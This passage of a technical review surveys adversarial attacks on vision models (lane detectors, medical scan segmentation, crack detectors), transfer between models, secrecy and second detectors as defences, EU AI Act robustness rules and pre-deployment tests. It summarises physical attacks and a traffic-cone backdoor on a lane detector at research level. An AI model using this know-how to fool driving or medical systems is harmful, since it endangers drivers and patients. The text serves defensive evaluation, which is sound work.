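*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compares four lane detectors on 20 recorded motorway drives. False lines computed for LaneATT worked against PolyLaneNet 90 per cent of the time when sending the car in either direction counted as success. This is strong transfer, but a drawn line has real contrast and both detectors are designed to find painted lines, so the result gives little evidence of whether they share any subtler weakness.

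A limited search found no newer measurement of transfer between lane detectors. Recent work on other parts of driving systems gives mixed results:

- *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters that resemble the road surface and fool detectors of three-dimensional objects. In tests on six detectors, the posters transferred better between detectors with the same backbone.
- *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches computed on two object detectors together also damaged detectors not used in computing them. The researchers printed and photographed some of the patches.
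- *Off the Rails* (2026) tests four driving planners, which choose a path directly from camera images. One digital perturbation, added to every frame, had almost no effect on planners of a different family and a partial effect within the same family.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes a poisoning attack on the lane detector LaneATT. After training on the poisoned data, the detector makes errors when a trigger, in this case traffic cones, appears in the image. The attack worked on 57 per cent of 100 photographs taken on closed roads. An attacker would need access to the training data, so protecting the camera or the finished model would not help.

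### Outlines of organs and tumours

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024), Malik, Saeed and colleagues trained six networks to segment three-dimensional scans and used each as both source and victim. Two networks are convolutional, two use transformers, and two use Mamba, a newer architecture that, like transformers, combines information across long distances.

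They report two scores, Dice and HD95. Dice is twice the volume shared by the predicted and correct regions, divided by the sum of their volumes, here multiplied by 100. HD95, the 95 per cent Hausdorff distance, measures boundary error: 95 per cent of the points on one outline lie within this distance of the other outline.

The next table averages their results over all six networks, for abdominal organs and for head and neck tumours. "Direct" means the source and victim are the same network. On clean scans, the average Dice score is 77.1 for organs and 73.0 for tumours, and the average HD95 is 10.3 for organs and 13.9 for tumours.

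| Data and attack | Dice points lost, direct | Dice points lost, transferred | HD95 increase, direct | HD95 increase, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs, random noise | 0.7 | – | 2.1 | – |
| Organs, FGSM | 21.9 | 5.2 | 31.8 | 3.9 |
| Organs, PGD | 41.3 | 3.0 | 74.8 | 3.2 |
| Organs, VAFA | 56.2 | 40.8 | 64.8 | 34.5 |
| Tumours, random noise | 2.3 | – | 0.8 | – |
| Tumours, FGSM | 26.8 | 14.1 | 22.8 | 7.4 |
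| Tumours, PGD | 38.9 | 11.6 | 64.4 | 8.1 |
| Tumours, VAFA | 26.7 | 8.4 | 23.5 | 5.6 |

FGSM and PGD were limited to brightness changes of 8 grey levels. VAFA has a different kind of limit because it alters the scan's frequency components, which are its slow and rapid variations in brightness. If tested with PGD alone, the organ networks would seem to share almost no weaknesses, but VAFA transfers nearly three quarters of its damage on the same data. On tumours, VAFA does worse than FGSM and PGD. Testing with a single attack can therefore be badly misleading about transfer.

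VAFA may also damage the scans in a way that would harm almost any network. One of the Mamba networks lost 57.7 Dice points on organ scans altered to fool a convolutional network, and 60.6 on scans altered to fool the Mamba network itself. Malik and colleagues found that gradual variations in brightness caused most of the damage. A control that randomly changed the same frequencies by the same amounts would show how much of the damage depends on the exact pattern. Edge detectors respond mainly to sharp local differences, so VAFA might work less well on them.

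The direct PGD attack on organs increases the average boundary error from about 10 to 85. An error that large probably means stray regions far from the organ, which a doctor would likely notice. A tumour outline slightly too small everywhere would change the scores less and could be more dangerous. These attacks maximise the total error, so they don't show how easily someone could produce a wrong outline that looks right.

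### Cracks and defects

A crack is a thin line that covers very few pixels, so finding one is close to ordinary edge detection. A crack detector that uses HED's design or its VGG16 filters might also share HED's weaknesses. A limited search found no adversarial tests of crack or defect detectors, though some may exist.

The 2ε limit on how much contrast an attacker can remove also applies to cracks. With ε = 6, a hairline crack 12 grey levels darker than the surrounding concrete (an invented figure) can disappear completely. A crack 60 levels darker would keep a contrast of at least 48, so a detector that missed it would have failed for some reason other than the crack disappearing.

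A contractor who supplies the photographs could make such a change digitally. Someone who controls the surface could fill or paint over the crack, but this is ordinary concealment and would also fool a person. Protecting the image files from alteration after capture would help against the digital change but not the physical one.

For inspection, a detector would be better measured by the share of whole cracks it misses, grouped by width and contrast, than by its average accuracy over many photographs.

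### Does keeping the model secret protect it?

Keeping a model secret makes a white-box attack harder, but Tencent Keen Security Lab still extracted Tesla's software from a car. Sato and colleagues assume that an attacker can buy or rent the same model of car and study it. A supplier who regularly sends parts to an inspection system can also learn about its model by seeing which parts pass, without access to the model's parameters.

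An attacker without such access has to rely on transfer. To show that secrecy protects a detector, its developer would need to compute attacks on models an outsider could obtain, such as the public backbone, open detectors for the same task and earlier versions of the product, and then test those attacks on the detector. If none did more harm than noise of the same size, secrecy would offer some protection against attacks computed on those models with the methods tested, though a stronger method could still succeed.

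*Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) reports that attacks rarely transfer between segmentation networks, and suggests that networks differ in how they use a region's surroundings. But *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (2021) describes a simple method for making attacks that transfer much better. It also examines attacks computed on the segmentation network's backbone classifier, which an outsider could often download.

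Perturbations made on an edge detector's backbone have not been tested against the detector itself. Cosgrove and Yuille tried perturbations from ResNet18 on HED, but not from VGG16, which is HED's backbone. Until someone runs that test, the available evidence does not support treating a model's secrecy as a defence.

### Is a second detector an independent check?

A second detector helps only if it is right when the first one is wrong. As a made-up example, suppose an attack fools detector A on 90 of 100 images and detector B on 30. Both would be wrong on about 27 images if their failures were independent, and on 30 if B failed only where A did. Neither figure applies if the attacker knows about both detectors and computes one perturbation to fool them together.

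A standard transfer matrix therefore underestimates the risk, because each attack in it is built from only one source model. The right test is to attack both detectors at once with the same total budget and count how often they make the same error in the same place. If the detectors disagree, the system can at least raise an alarm.

*CrACK* (2026) comes closest to a test of this kind. It attacks segmentation systems that combine CLIP, a model that links images with words, with information from a second vision model such as SAM or DINO. On one dataset, one of these systems scored 64.45 after an attack on CLIP alone and 2.88 after an attack on both the grouping of pixels and the final prediction. Adding a model therefore need not make a system robust. The result does not measure how well a cross-check would work, because these systems merge information from their models into one answer instead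 of using one model to check the other.

In the Camry experiment, the lane departure warning never sounded because it relied on the same lane detector as the steering. The forward collision warning sounded in 5 of the 10 runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never activated. Features that look separate to the driver may share a component or have their own weaknesses.

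Two camera-based detectors also don't protect against a false line painted on the road, since both may correctly detect the paint. Sato and colleagues suggest checking lanes against a detailed map or a lidar sensor, which measures reflected laser light. Both options cost more, and a map can disagree with the camera for harmless reasons, such as an error in the car's estimated position. A map check, like a second detector, therefore needs a measured false alarm rate.

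### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers should take measures against. The legal text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for such measures "where appropriate" and describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

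The requirements do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation known as the Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own EU safety laws.

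Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists both medical devices and vehicles under the August 2028 date, but the Act as adopted in 2024 treats the two differently. Medical devices are in Section A of Annex I, so Article 15 applies directly to those that count as high-risk, generally those that need an outside safety assessment. Vehicles are in Section B, and Article 2 exempts them from most of the Act, including Article 15, but the EU must take those requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. The Omnibus may have changed how the Act treats particular products, so manufacturers should check the amended text.

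An inspection system's risk category depends on its use. A crack detector may count as high-risk if it is a safety component of machinery or critical infrastructure, while a scratch detector for furniture probably does not.

Article 15 sets no perturbation budget, attack method or pass mark. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and aim to help with the standards and benchmarks that will have to supply the details. The NIST taxonomy is voluntary guidance, and developers can use its categories to state which attacks a test covered.

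### Tests before deployment

A developer could run the following tests on the complete system, with the same camera processing, file format and resizing as in real use.

1. Fix the threshold and every other setting on clean images, and do not adjust them after the attack. Report missed and false boundaries separately, along with the worst individual cases, because the ODS F-score's refitted threshold can hide a general rise or fall in the output.

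2. Test digital attacks at ε = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, with smaller steps at smaller budgets. Compare each result with random noise and a shuffled perturbation of the same size. For physical attacks, vary the size, contrast and position of the marks, and photograph printed versions from several distances and in different light.

3. Run adaptive attacks on the whole system, including any alarm or filter, and increase the number of steps until the damage stops growing. Use several attack methods and goals, including a plausible wrong boundary as well as the largest possible error. When Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, applied stronger attacks to segmentation networks known for their robustness, most proved far more sensitive than earlier tests had indicated.

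4. Compute attacks on the public backbone, on open detectors for the same task, on earlier versions of the product and on several of these models together. Include one attack that alters slow variations in brightness, as VAFA does. If a second detector serves as a check, attack both detectors at once.

5. Measure the final decision. For lane keeping, this means how far the car moves sideways within 2.5 seconds when its steering affects the next camera frame. For a medical outline, it means the change in the treatment plan after a doctor has reviewed it, and for inspection, whether a dangerous crack still leads to a repair.

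The last test can change the conclusion in either direction. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that hid more than 70 per cent of objects from a detector had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects over time and plans a route. The opposite problem appeared in the 2021 comparison of four lane detectors, where LaneATT was the most robust by the usual scores but the most vulnerable when the researchers simulated the drive.

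*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) shows how the usual scores can mislead. Under attack, the F-score of the detector SCNN fell from 75 to 28 per cent and that of PolyLaneNet from 50 to 19. SCNN still scored higher, but a car would probably have driven better with PolyLaneNet. In the published example, PolyLaneNet's lines stayed roughly parallel to the real lane, while SCNN's curved sharply away from it.

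The number of test scenes limits how strongly a test can show that a system resists an attack. If an attack fails in all n independent scenes, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95 per cent confidence. That upper limit is 26 per cent for 10 scenes and about 1 per cent for 300.
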